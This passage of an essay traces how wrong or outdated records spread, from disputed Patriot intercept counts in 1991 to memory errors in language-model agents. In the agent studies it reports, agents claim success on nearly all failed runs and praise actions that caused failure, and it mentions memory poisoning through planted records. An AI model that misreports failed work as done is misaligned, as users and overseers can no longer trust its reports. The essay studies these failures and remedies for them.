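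The Army had reasonable replies. Major General Jay Garner told Congress that this had been "a war, not a test range", and that the Army knew the Patriot had succeeded operationally, though it had no scientific proof. The Army's broader definition of success also makes some sense, because a base is safe if the missile misses it, even if the warhead still works. Israeli assessors counted any explosion on the ground as a failure, so they and the Army could have scored the same engagement differently even with perfect data.

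Raytheon and the Army also pointed to the war's outcome. Israel stayed out of the war, the coalition held together and few civilians died. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, likewise credits the Patriot with keeping the campaign on schedule and gives no kill count. These results are important, but they do not show how many warheads the interceptors destroyed, because a defence can reassure people even if it misses nearly everything.

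The strongest evidence of misses came from television footage. Lewis and Postol, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied footage of 33 attempted intercepts. The fireball from an exploding interceptor stays almost still, while a Scud at a typical intercept altitude moves about 70 metres between video frames. An analyst can use that distance as a unit to measure the gap between the fireball and the Scud. The Scud may have moved up to one unit between the explosion and the first frame that shows the fireball, so a gap of *N* units means the interceptor missed by at least *N* − 1 units.

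In one engagement over Riyadh the gap was about nine units, which Lewis and Postol estimate at roughly 630 metres. A camera pointed nearly along the Scud's path would foreshorten its movement, but even if one unit were only 7 metres, the miss would be at least 56 metres. In a few cases the fireball covered the Scud, and the video could not rule out a hit. Lewis and Postol found no unambiguous evidence that a Patriot had destroyed even one warhead.

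GAO rejected this evidence too. In GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), experts said that the cameras were too slow and that nobody can measure a miss distance from a single viewpoint. GAO did not analyse the videos itself. Sullivan and colleagues examined the method and found most of the objections weak. They agree that the videos cannot give an exact miss distance, but a large enough apparent miss still shows a real one.

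The videos cover only about two-thirds of the engagements, and many of those only in part. The Patriot's true success rate was probably low. Israel's wartime defence minister and its chief of staff both said later that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. But the 91% of engagements without strong evidence of success were not necessarily misses. GAO concluded that the Patriot's computer data could not prove whether the system had destroyed the warheads. Hildreth acknowledged that better data might show the Army was right.

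### Debris, decoys and fuel trucks

The Army's records also included shots at the wrong objects. Iraq had lengthened the Scud's fuel tanks and lightened its warhead to increase its range. The modified missile flew at 2.0 to 2.2 km per second, faster than the 1.6 to 1.8 of the Soviet missiles that the Patriot's designers had planned for, and it often broke up on the way down. A US commander in Israel said his crews had trained for missiles that flew more predictably.

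Five incoming Scuds could look like fifteen on a radar screen. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* (1992) reports that crews fired 55% of their interceptors at warheads, 30% at debris and 15% at false targets. They therefore fired about 71 of the 158 interceptors, or 45%, at something other than a warhead. The computer could log a probable kill against a falling fuel tank as easily as against a warhead, which may help explain why operators recorded destroying more warheads than there were missiles.

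The Iraqis probably did not plan this, but an opponent can get the same effect with decoys. Suppose 20 missiles and 60 decoys arrive, and the crew takes all of them for missiles. It shoots down half of the missiles and, because the decoys are slower, 90% of the decoys. The crew logs 10 + 54 = 64 successes in 80 engagements, or 80%, although half of the missiles got through. Under the rule that no damage means a kill, the 6 decoys that the crew missed would also count as successes, raising the total to 70, or 88%.

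Air crews made similar errors in 1991 when they attacked Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Many of the vehicles they counted as destroyed launchers turned out to be fuel trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers. After the war, United Nations inspectors found no hard evidence that air attacks had destroyed a single mobile launcher. The pilots had hit real vehicles and watched them explode, so better film of the explosions would not have corrected the records unless someone also inspected the wreckage.

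### Outcomes that nobody sees

A success rate also depends on which objects it leaves out. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army claimed a perfect intercept record for the Patriot, but its own report documented 23 Iraqi launches and nine intercepts, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). At least one of the other missiles didn't need to be intercepted, because it blew up soon after launch. But a rate that counts only the missiles a battery engaged leaves out any that it should have engaged and didn't.

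Suppose 100 new weapons arrive in a month. The classifier labels 60 as threats, which the crew engages, and 40 as harmless. Ten of those 40 cause damage that investigators link to a track. The other 30 fall in open country or are reconnaissance drones that fly home, and they stay in the files as birds or airliners. The records now contain 70 known threats, so the classifier appears to have recognised 86% of threats when it actually recognised 60%.

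The opposite error, classifying a harmless object as a threat, can go uncorrected for just as long. If the crew also shoots down 10 harmless balloons and logs them as threats, the records will show that the classifier caught 70 of 80 threats, or 88%, so its mistakes will have raised its score. People notice the error when the object is a crewed allied aircraft, as in 2003, but perhaps nobody will report a missing balloon.

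Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have appeared in court, so a program trained to predict missed court dates has no outcomes for the people judges considered risky. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, policing, auditing and wildlife conservation.

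Banks have the same problem, because they see repayments only from applicants whose loans they approved. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi and Lessmann (2024) tested two responses on synthetic and real data. Inferring outcomes for rejected applicants and adding them to the training data had only modest potential to improve the scoring model, while correcting how the bank evaluates the model was much more promising. If this carries over to air defence, the first step would be to stop trusting the 86%, and the second would be to guess what the ignored tracks were.

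De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections often fail here. A common correction gives extra weight to recorded cases that resemble the missing ones. But if crews always ignore slow, low tracks, there are no recorded cases of that kind to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. This could backfire with a new weapon, since crews with the same training and software may all agree and be wrong.

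*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers to help compensate for missing outcomes, since one person may obtain an outcome in a case that another would leave without one. The method requires cases to be assigned to people more or less at random. Air defence batteries may differ in how readily they fire, but they don't meet this requirement, because they guard different places and an opponent chooses which of them to attack.

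The best test would use an unbiased sample. A bank could get one by lending to randomly chosen applicants, including those it would normally reject, but *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls this very costly. An air defence unit can't fire at random airliners or let random missiles through, but it could send an aircraft or a search team to check a random sample of the tracks it ignored.

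Some outcomes will remain unknown even then. A medical study, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), covers patients whose treatment made it impossible to know whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions for these patients separately, against experts' guesses, and uses the usual measures for patients whose outcome is certain. Hildreth had suggested a similar approach to the Army in 1992, adding the categories "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". In its revised study, the Army scored two engagements as unknown.

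## How reuse spreads wrong records

A wrong record does little harm until someone uses it to decide what to do about the next object. That decision produces another record, which may repeat the mistake. In the earlier example, only 38 of the 68 logged successes were real, so software that picked one at random as a guide would pick a false one 44% of the time.

### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

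Computer scientists use the term "case-based reasoning" for solving new problems with old cases. Ullmann, Jin and Becker (2007), in *Hardware Support for QoS-based Function Allocation in Reconfigurable Systems*, trace it to work in the early 1980s and note its wide use in help desks since the 1990s. According to *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (2025), the standard cycle, which Aamodt and Plaza described in 1994, has four steps. A program retrieves the stored cases most like the new problem, reuses their solution, revises it to fit, and retains the new problem and solution as another case.

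*Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning* (2014) explains that the revise step includes testing whether the solution worked. Ian Watson later added a review of whether a new case is worth keeping, as *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) recounts. Only these two checks can keep a wrong result out of the store, because retrieval looks at similarity alone. Ullmann and colleagues give a typical formula for one feature:

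similarity = 1 − d / (1 + d_max)

Here *d* is the difference between the new value and the stored one, and *d_max* is the largest possible difference. The program then averages the results across features, weighting them if some features matter more than others.

Suppose an object flies at 60 metres per second at an altitude of 200 metres. In one past record, the crew used a gun against a "drone" flying at 50 metres per second and 300 metres. In another, they used an interceptor against a cruise missile flying at 240 metres per second and 100 metres. If the largest possible differences are 300 metres per second and 1,000 metres, the similarities are 0.93 and 0.65, so the program suggests the gun. The calculation doesn't include whether the recorded "drone" really was one or whether the gun brought it down, so a wrong record ranks above a correct one whenever its track is more similar to the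 new object's.

Many AI agents, programs in which a large language model carries out a task in several steps, now work in a similar way. *Memento* (2025) describes such an agent mathematically as a cycle of retrieving a case, reusing and revising it, evaluating the result and storing it. Its formula defines the stored reward as the true one, but the outcome in an air defence log is an observer's judgement, which may be wrong.

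### Four rules for what to store

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) used three agents to test how much it matters what an agent keeps in memory. The first writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and the second plans a car's path for the next three seconds. The third is a closed-set threat classifier for computer networks, which assigns traffic to one of 33 kinds of attack or to a single harmless type.

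Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under one of four storage rules. It stored nothing new, every result, the results that a language model approved, or only the results that matched the known right answer. The last rule stands in for a careful human reviewer. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right.

| Rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection | Records held by the intrusion agent at the end |
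| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.25% | 100 |
| Store everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.00% | 1,300 |
| Automatic filter | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.67% | 1,083 |
| Filter that knows the truth | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.33% | 860 |

Storing everything lowered the driving agent's score by eight percentage points. It hardly affected the intrusion agent, which got 720 of 1,200 cases right instead of 723. The automatic filter raised that to 728 and the perfect filter to 760. With 1,200 cases, chance can easily move the score by a percentage point or two, so only the gain from the perfect filter might be more than noise.

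The memory sizes help explain why the automatic filter did so little for the intrusion agent. The filter approved 983 new records, but the agent gave only 728 right answers, so at least 255 of the approved records were wrong. The filter accepted more than half of the agent's 472 mistakes.

Even a poor filter can be useful. The health agent's filter only checked whether the language model classified its task as finished. By the same calculation, more than half of the records the filter approved were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 16.9% to 31.4%.

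Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had led to bad results in at least five uses. When they judged the results against known answers, the intrusion agent's accuracy rose from 63.33% to 67.67%. When a language model judged the results, accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, well below the 60.25% the agent reached when it stored no new records. They explain that a poor judge sometimes removes useful records. A defender who used unreliable outcomes to clean up an engagement log could make it worse in the same way.

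### Experience-following

Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this experience-following. They found it in all three agents, and in the driving agent with two stronger language models. An agent can therefore repeat the mistakes in bad records as well as the successes in good ones.

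This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because both similarities are running averages that change as the memory grows. A second experiment tests the cause more directly. The driving agent retrieved the same records as before, but with the stored paths replaced by correct ones. Its performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything or used the automatic filter, the gap between the ordinary and corrected versions widened over time, as expected if errors were spreading from record to record. The gap closed when the agent used the perfect filter.

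An agent can also get worse without storing anything new. When the team added random errors to the driving agent's original records, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

Wrong records are hard to notice once an agent relies on them. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted facts in the memory of a model that answers questions about long conversations that include pictures. The distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. Four-fifths of the distortions were still in memory at the end. When asked to diagnose its failures without being told what had gone wrong, the model detected no error in two-thirds of these cases. When given feedback, it mostly attributed the failures to the answering step, because the record seemed to support the answer.

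*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) likewise finds that errors can last through several turns of a conversation, mainly because the model writes them into memory. Correcting the memory stopped more of the spread than correcting the later questions that an error had influenced.

### A model of the loop

A simple model shows how far errors can spread. Suppose an agent works in batches and takes guidance for each case from a random record of the previous batch. It errs 10% of the time after a correct record and 80% of the time after a wrong one. If *w* is the share of wrong records in memory, the next batch has an error rate of

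e = 0.10(1 − w) + 0.80w = 0.10 + 0.70w

If the agent stores everything, *w* is the error rate of the previous batch. The error rate then rises until it levels off at about 33%, since 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.33 ≈ 0.33.

Now add a filter that keeps every correct result and rejects three quarters of the wrong ones. The share of wrong records becomes

w = 0.25e / (0.25e + 1 − e)

and the error rate settles at about 12%. Both rows of the table start from a memory without errors.

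| Rule | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Store everything | 10% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| Filter out three quarters of errors | 10% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.4% |

The filter works well because it breaks the loop early. In the long run, only about 3% of the records in memory are wrong, so wrong records seldom mislead the agent.

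Suppose the filter checks whether an object's measurements fit its label. A new weapon with the same measurements as a known type passes this check every time. The filter accepts errors about the new weapon as readily as correct results, so *w* equals *e* again and the error rate for that weapon returns to 33%. If one object in ten is the new weapon and the agent draws on separate records for it, the overall error rate rises only slightly, from 12.4% to 14.5%, so the average doesn't reveal the much higher rate for the new weapon.

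A filter can also favour errors, because a correct report of a new weapon may look odd while one that calls it a familiar type looks normal. If the filter keeps every wrong report about the weapon but only half of the correct ones, the error rate for that weapon settles at 65%, almost twice the rate without a filter.

The model assumes that the agent is sometimes right about the new weapon, but a closed-set classifier has no label for the weapon and so is always wrong about it. Rejecting three quarters of its records of the weapon leaves a smaller set in which every label is still wrong. Someone has to supply the right label from outside the classifier.

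An opponent may also influence what the defender stores, for instance by sending decoys that crews log as successes. Security researchers call such attacks on AI agents "memory poisoning". The filter in the model then has to catch errors that the opponent chose because they look correct.

The figures of 10% and 80% are invented, and real agents may follow their memory less closely. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave an agent 30 everyday tasks in simulated phone and web apps. It succeeded on 23% of them without stored rules, 40% with useful rules and 20% with wrong ones. If we use the error rates for useful and wrong rules (60% and 80%) in the model, storing everything leads to 75% errors and the filter to 67%. Storing everything is then slightly better than having no memory, which leads to 77% errors. But the test had only 30 tasks, and another language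 model wrote the rules for it, so they were not records of real runs.

Wang and colleagues also describe how an error can survive the deletion of its source. An agent follows a wrong rule, the memory keeps a record of what it did, and the agent later derives the same rule again from that record. In most of the six settings they examined, rules descended from a harmful rule were more likely to be harmful themselves, though they say this association does not establish that the first rule caused the second. Under this mechanism, an air defence unit that deleted a false record would also have to find the later engagements that the record had guided.

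Filtering before storage raised the final success rate of one of their agents from 38.7% to 46.0% on a simulated shopping site. The team's own design keeps the records of past runs, but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterward. This design reached 56.0% on the same site, and its success rate fell to 44.0% when the filtered rules were added as permanent guidance. Filtering can improve a weak memory, but it isn't always the best way to use the records.

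### Learning from one's own labels

Retraining can create the same loop. Developers who have thousands of new recordings and nobody to label them may use the classifier's own labels to train its next version. If the classifier labelled a new missile "fighter", the next version learns from that wrong label. Researchers call this confirmation bias, because the model's predictions become evidence for the same predictions.

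A closed-set classifier's confidence can be just as high for a new weapon as for a known one, so keeping only confident labels, a common precaution, may not help here.

The loop can also disable a detector of unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier one-feature example, a distance score easily flags a new weapon at *x* = 4, four standard deviations from the first type's average of 2. Suppose developers add as many recordings of the new weapon as they have of the first type, and label them all as the first type. If the new weapon's values have the same spread, the first type's average moves to 3 and its standard deviation grows from 0.5 to 1.1. The new weapon is then only 0.9 standard deviations from the average, so the score no longer flags it.

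Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, measured how wrong labels affect radar recognition. They used the MSTAR dataset, on which good networks score near 99% when trained with correct labels. In one test, they gave a share of the training images random wrong labels. In the other, they swapped labels between vehicles that look alike, such as two models of Soviet tank. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images for ordinary training and two established remedies, DivideMix and ELR.

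| Training method | 20% random errors | 40% random errors | 20% look-alike errors | 40% look-alike errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 77.9% | 94.5% | 76.9% |
| DivideMix | 97.0% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 76.7% |
| ELR | 98.1% | 96.4% | 85.6% | 76.0% |

With 60% random errors, accuracy under ordinary training fell to 54.9%. The remedies recovered most of the loss from random errors but did worse than ordinary training when the errors confused similar classes. A classifier is more likely to make the second kind of error about a new weapon, since it tends to choose the known type that looks most similar.

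Fu and colleagues' own method held up better, with 90.7% accuracy at 40% look-alike errors. It trains two networks side by side and adds physical features of the radar echo to the image. Networks learn correct labels faster than wrong ones, so an example that remains hard to fit early in training probably has a wrong label. Each network flags these examples for the other, which makes either one less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

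Every mislabelled vehicle in these tests still belonged to one of the ten types, and the training set held correctly labelled examples of each. But recordings of a new weapon could all carry the same wrong label. The network might then learn them as quickly as correct examples, in which case the method would not flag them.

### Failures that look like successes

Some agents store written lessons instead of whole runs, and these lessons can recommend actions that contributed to a failure. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn only from failed runs, without telling them the runs had failed. People then checked the lessons. Across eleven combinations of model, method and task, 19.7% to 43.8% of the updates presented something that had contributed to the failure as good practice.

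One agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp in a simulated house. It searched ten drawers and then found the statue on the first shelf. It left the statue there, went to look for a lamp and ran out of moves. In the lesson it stored, the agent praised its thorough search because the search had "successfully located the target statue". The Patriot computer of 1991 similarly treated an intermediate step as success when it reported a probable kill because an interceptor had exploded near its target.

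These percentages do not measure how often agents mistake failures for successes in ordinary use, because every run in the study had failed. With the same learning method, the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol made this error less often than the smaller Qwen3.5-27B in two of three environments, but slightly more often in the third.

Keeping only the lessons that people had verified made the agents somewhat better at tasks they had failed before, but in four of five cases they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. Telling the agents the outcome of each failed run helped only a little, while learning from runs that had actually succeeded helped much more. An engagement log would therefore need some confirmed successes, which are scarce when a weapon is new.

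Lessons drawn from accurate records can also be wrong. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 19 visual puzzles without memory. It then went through the same puzzles with the correct solutions, rewriting its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

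More capable agents that managed their own notes also declined from their peaks over 400 steps. GPT-5.5 started at 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting dropped the conditions under which a lesson held and merged cases that did not belong together. They recommend keeping the original records and summarising them only when there is good reason to. In an air defence log, the danger would be keeping a rule like "slow, low objects are drones" after losing the details of the engagements behind it.

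### What well-filtered memory adds

Memory can help agents a great deal when they know which of their past runs succeeded. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, gave agents this information after every task. On four sets of multi-step tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time on average with a standard method that stores no lessons from past tasks, and 78% with a memory that it could search, prune and reorganise.

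Including failed runs seriously harmed a simpler memory that only retrieved similar cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 59% of simulated household tasks when this memory stored only successes and on 25% when it stored failures too. With failures included, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 74% to 76% on the same tasks but fell from 46% to 27% on simulated science experiments.

Another option is to let the agent check a record before following it. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) first looked at 355 cases in which agents with a memory failed a task that the same model had solved in all three attempts without one. Using a language model, they attributed 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20% of all cases. In most of the other failures attributed to a stored item, the agent had misused a valid item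 or applied it in the wrong situation, so filtering out incorrect items would not have helped.

The WikiTrace system links every lesson to the full record of the run that produced it. The agent can open that record if a lesson is vague, contradicts another or comes from a failure. Averaged over eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 out of 100 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and links. Of the tasks it usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links added.

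None of the agents in these studies controlled weapons. Most worked on benchmarks where a program could check each result within seconds, and few faced anyone trying to mislead them. Errors probably spread the same way in any system that reuses its own results, but the percentages may differ.

The remedies also need information that an air defence unit may lack. Perfect filtering requires knowing what each object was and whether the shot worked. WikiTrace needs the original data, which American Patriot units did not routinely record in 1991.

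## When a correct record goes out of date

An accurate record of a past engagement can become a poor guide when the opponent changes its weapons. Suppose a gun shot down a slow propeller drone, and the opponent then fits the drone with a jet engine. The record is still accurate, so even a perfect filter for false records would keep it, and checking it against the original radar data would reveal no mistake. Following it could still be a bad decision, because the gun now has much less time to fire.

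A peacetime recording of a radar goes out of date in the same way when the radar switches to a war reserve mode. Better evidence about the past can correct a mislabelled engagement, but it can't show that a correct record is out of date, which requires evidence about the present. Several experiments from 2026 isolate this problem. After a software agent succeeds at a task, researchers change its environment without notice and then give it a similar task.

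### Tools that changed without notice

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built three small office services: a calendar, a task list and a mail client. Each had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, an agent has to enter a meeting's participants under "attendees" in one version of the calendar and under "guests" in the other. In other pairs, a number changes meaning, so priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other. An agent that uses the old form gets no error message. The calendar confirms the request, ignores the field it does not recognise and stores a meeting without participants.

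Two groups of agents repeated an earlier task until they actually succeeded, then did a similar final task. The version stayed the same for one group, so its experience was valid, but changed between tasks for the other, so its experience was outdated. A third group did only the final task. The team tested six language models and ran every change in both directions, for a total of 12,624 runs across all conditions.

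| What the agent could find out about the current version | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete documentation: a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, the only source for the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, new field or value also in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
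| Complete documentation, a number changes its meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

With incomplete documentation, agents without experience had to guess. They were always right when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0. Valid experience raised the success rate by 37 percentage points, and outdated experience lowered it by 40. The team did not preregister this part of the study. The earlier request had also stated what the numbers meant, so the agents were following an explicit rule.

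With complete documentation, the agent could find the right answer with one search. In the third row, it didn't need to search, because the task's tool definition listed "guests". About half of the runs with outdated experience still failed.

### Why experienced agents did not notice

Agents with experience of an earlier task, whether valid or outdated, searched the documentation before making their change in at most 6% of runs. Agents without experience searched it in every run where it was the only source for the fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. The agents' written reasoning referred to the earlier task in 24% of runs with valid experience and 25% of runs with outdated experience. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but kept the field anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

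The agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of 438 with incomplete documentation. An agent that stored these reports would have false records of success as well as outdated ones.

Successful runs differed from failed ones mostly in whether the agent looked at the stored result afterwards. In the tests where the tool definition was up to date, agents used the old form and then looked at the result in 97 runs, and they corrected the mistake in 94 of them. They used the old form without looking in 184 runs, and 183 of those failed. The models differed so much in how often they looked that the averages in the table are a poor guide to any single model. Qwen3.8-Flash always looked and succeeded in every run, while MiniMax-M3 never looked and succeeded in 5% of runs.

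Agents with outdated experience did worse the more of it they had. They succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. This fits experience-following, since an agent with ten similar successes has more to imitate.

The damage from outdated experience also depended on the form of the memory. In tasks that the agent could hardly do without its earlier experience, outdated experience lowered success by 53 percentage points when the agent had the whole earlier conversation, 30 with a saved script, 27 with a file of notes and 20 with the three most relevant notes. Retrieving relevant notes, which had the smallest loss, is the closest of these to searching an engagement log. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often, but Xu and colleagues did not test why.

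### Remedies and their price

The team then gave reminders or extra information to agents with outdated experience. The number of calls to the language model shows how much computation a task took. Agents with valid experience and no additions made about three calls per task.

| What the team added | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
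| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and a notice of the update | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
| The same instruction, attached to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The service shows the stored result after each change | 79% | 4.6 | – | – |
| Instruction to check the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

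Announcing the update barely helped. Agents with the standing instruction followed it in 98% of the earlier tasks but only 4% of the final ones. Attaching the instruction to the request made every agent search, but this solved the problem only when the documentation contained the answer. Checking the result worked in both settings but required more than twice as many calls as a task with valid experience.

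Earlier research may have missed the problem because researchers often write the agent's history themselves. When Xu and colleagues wrote a history that ended with a check of the result, the agents copied the check along with the outdated method, and 88% succeeded, compared with 46% when the history came from the agents' own earlier task. A military test that gave a system tidy, expert-written engagement records could overestimate its performance for the same reason.

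### Nineteen outdated lines

*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents that type commands to find, clean or move objects in a simulated house. For each of 134 tasks, the agent received records of ten similar runs, all successful. Some of the recorded commands were in an older form that the simulator no longer used.

A language model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 72.4% of tasks without the records and 20.1% with them. A model with 72 billion fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. Translating the outdated commands, which changed 19 of 877 lines, raised success to 82.1% for the smaller model and 88.1% for the larger. The records were also very long. Cutting them to about an eighth of their length raised the smaller model's success only to 23.1% but the larger model's to 80.6%, so length explains much of the larger model's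 loss.

Records of old successes were useful once their commands were updated. With newly collected records, the smaller model reached 79.9%. But updating the old records relied on a fixed list that paired old commands with new ones, so someone had to know exactly what had changed. The change was also to the agent's own commands, which makes it more like a software update to a launcher than a new enemy missile.

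### Checking a record before using it

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, changed facts in the environment instead. Their agents worked in simulated phone apps and did each task six times. After the third attempt, the researchers changed the data without telling the agents, for example by giving a friend's phone number to someone else. An agent that relied on its memory of the friend's account would then pay the wrong person.

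One remedy stores the facts behind each remembered answer, along with a short program that can read them again. For a payment, the facts might be the phone number, the contact it belongs to and that contact's email address. Before reusing the answer, the program reads the current values. If any value differs from the stored one, the agent discards the answer and solves the task from scratch.

| Agent | Success, nothing changed | Success after a silent change | Wrong-target actions after the change, in 849 runs |
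| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 72.4% | 68.9% | 1 |
| Memory without a check | 83.4% | 18.4% | 143 |
| Memory with a check | 80.7% | 70.6% | 1 |

These results cover the 700 tasks for which the researchers had designed checks by hand or compared against them. Whether unchecked memory is worth having depends on how often the facts change. If *p* is the share of tasks affected by a change, the success rates are

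without a check: 0.834(1 − p) + 0.184p

no memory: 0.724(1 − p) + 0.689p

Unchecked memory and no memory succeed equally often at *p* = 0.18, and below that unchecked memory succeeds more often. By the same calculation, checked memory is better than unchecked memory once *p* exceeds about 0.05. In a war the opponent influences *p*, and in a raid using only a new weapon it could be 1. The calculation counts every failure equally, although paying a stranger is worse than leaving a payment undone.

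Accurate retrieval did not prevent failures after a change. In another test, the agents used reworded requests to search a shared memory of 56 tasks. They found the right record at least 96% of the time when it was there, but their success rate fell from 91.7% before a change to 25.6% after one. Deleting records after a fixed time was not enough either. When changes came at irregular moments, the best time limit gave 70% success after a change, compared with 89% for a version of the check that also shows the agent what has changed.

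A check covers only the facts its designers chose. To verify which song in a collection was the most popular, a compact check read the list of songs and the play counts of the top three. In 18 tests, the researchers then moved a lower-ranked song to the top, and the compact check missed the change every time. A full scan caught all 18 changes but needed about three times as many readings.

Agents may also choose the wrong records to check when they have little time. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent inherited six short notes about a business and could look up the sources of two before deciding what to do. One note warned against a discount that had once lost customers, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, checked that note's source in about one run in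 five and followed the outdated warning in about 75% of runs.

In the main run, redirecting one of the two checks to the warning cut the share of outdated decisions from 77% to 3%, but this required knowing which note mattered. A general instruction to prefer notes that limit an option under consideration worked about as well in a related test. Adding the date of the latest source record to each note did not clearly change what the agents checked. With four checks instead of two, the agents selected the warning 89% of the time, but an air defence crew with seconds to act may not have time for four checks.

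WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system, links each lesson to the run behind it. Comparing the two can reveal that an agent drew the wrong lesson, but it would not reveal that "attendees" has since become "guests", because the original run did succeed with "attendees".

### Looking for false memories inside the model

Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, tried to detect a misleading memory before the model answers. Their method, FAME, gives the model a set of stored examples and a hypothetical question about a changed situation. It then measures how far the question moves the model's hidden state, the numbers that the network computes internally:

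Δ = average over i of [h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + qᵢ)]

Here *h* is the hidden state, *q′* is the hypothetical question, *qᵢ* is the question from one stored example, and *M₋ᵢ* is the memory without that example. If the change should not affect the model's answer, FAME computes the Mahalanobis distance of this shift and flags a large value. If the answer should change, FAME flags a shift that does not go far enough towards the new answer.

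The team tested this on a small language model with six stored examples at a time. When the examples were film reviews and the new texts were tweets, FAME had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for similarity between the new text and the stored ones and 0.61 for the model's confidence in its answer. FAME scored between 0.76 and 0.97 across all the controlled tests, and between 0.72 and 0.86 on more realistic mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks. Adding more stored examples could make a false memory stronger. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added more earlier tasks.

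FAME needs access to the model's hidden states, which a defender would have for its own software. It also needs someone to think of the change in advance and decide whether the old response should still apply afterward. FAME could therefore help a defender prepare for a foreseeable change, such as a faster engine on a known drone, but it helps much less with a change nobody has imagined.

### Records of failures and general lessons

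An agent can use a log of successes to see what once worked and a log of failures to judge when to look further. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compares the two on 720 requests that required an agent to find and combine several software tools. The agent answered 68.1% correctly without memory, 71.0% with lessons from failures, 72.2% with lessons from successes and 73.2% with both. The differences between the three kinds of memory were too small to rule out chance.

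The lessons did affect how the agent worked. With lessons from failures, it found 81.0% of the tools it needed, compared with 75.2% without memory. Lessons from successes reduced the average number of steps from 6.1 to 5.4. Lessons also raised accuracy for another user with mostly different tasks, from 72.0% to 75.0%, and to 78.5% when the agent kept updating them. This suggests that a general lesson can help outside the situation it came from. But the mix of tasks stayed constant over time, so the study did not test whether such lessons still help after a change like the one from "attendees" to "guests".

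Lee and colleagues also found that, in two of their simulated environments, lessons from failed runs helped more than lessons from successful ones, and using both worked best. Failure lessons alone were riskier, and agents given only those failed more than 9% of the tasks they usually solved without memory. Access to the original runs reduced this to 7.1% in one environment and 8.9% in the other. A warning from a failure can also go out of date, as the one about the discount did.

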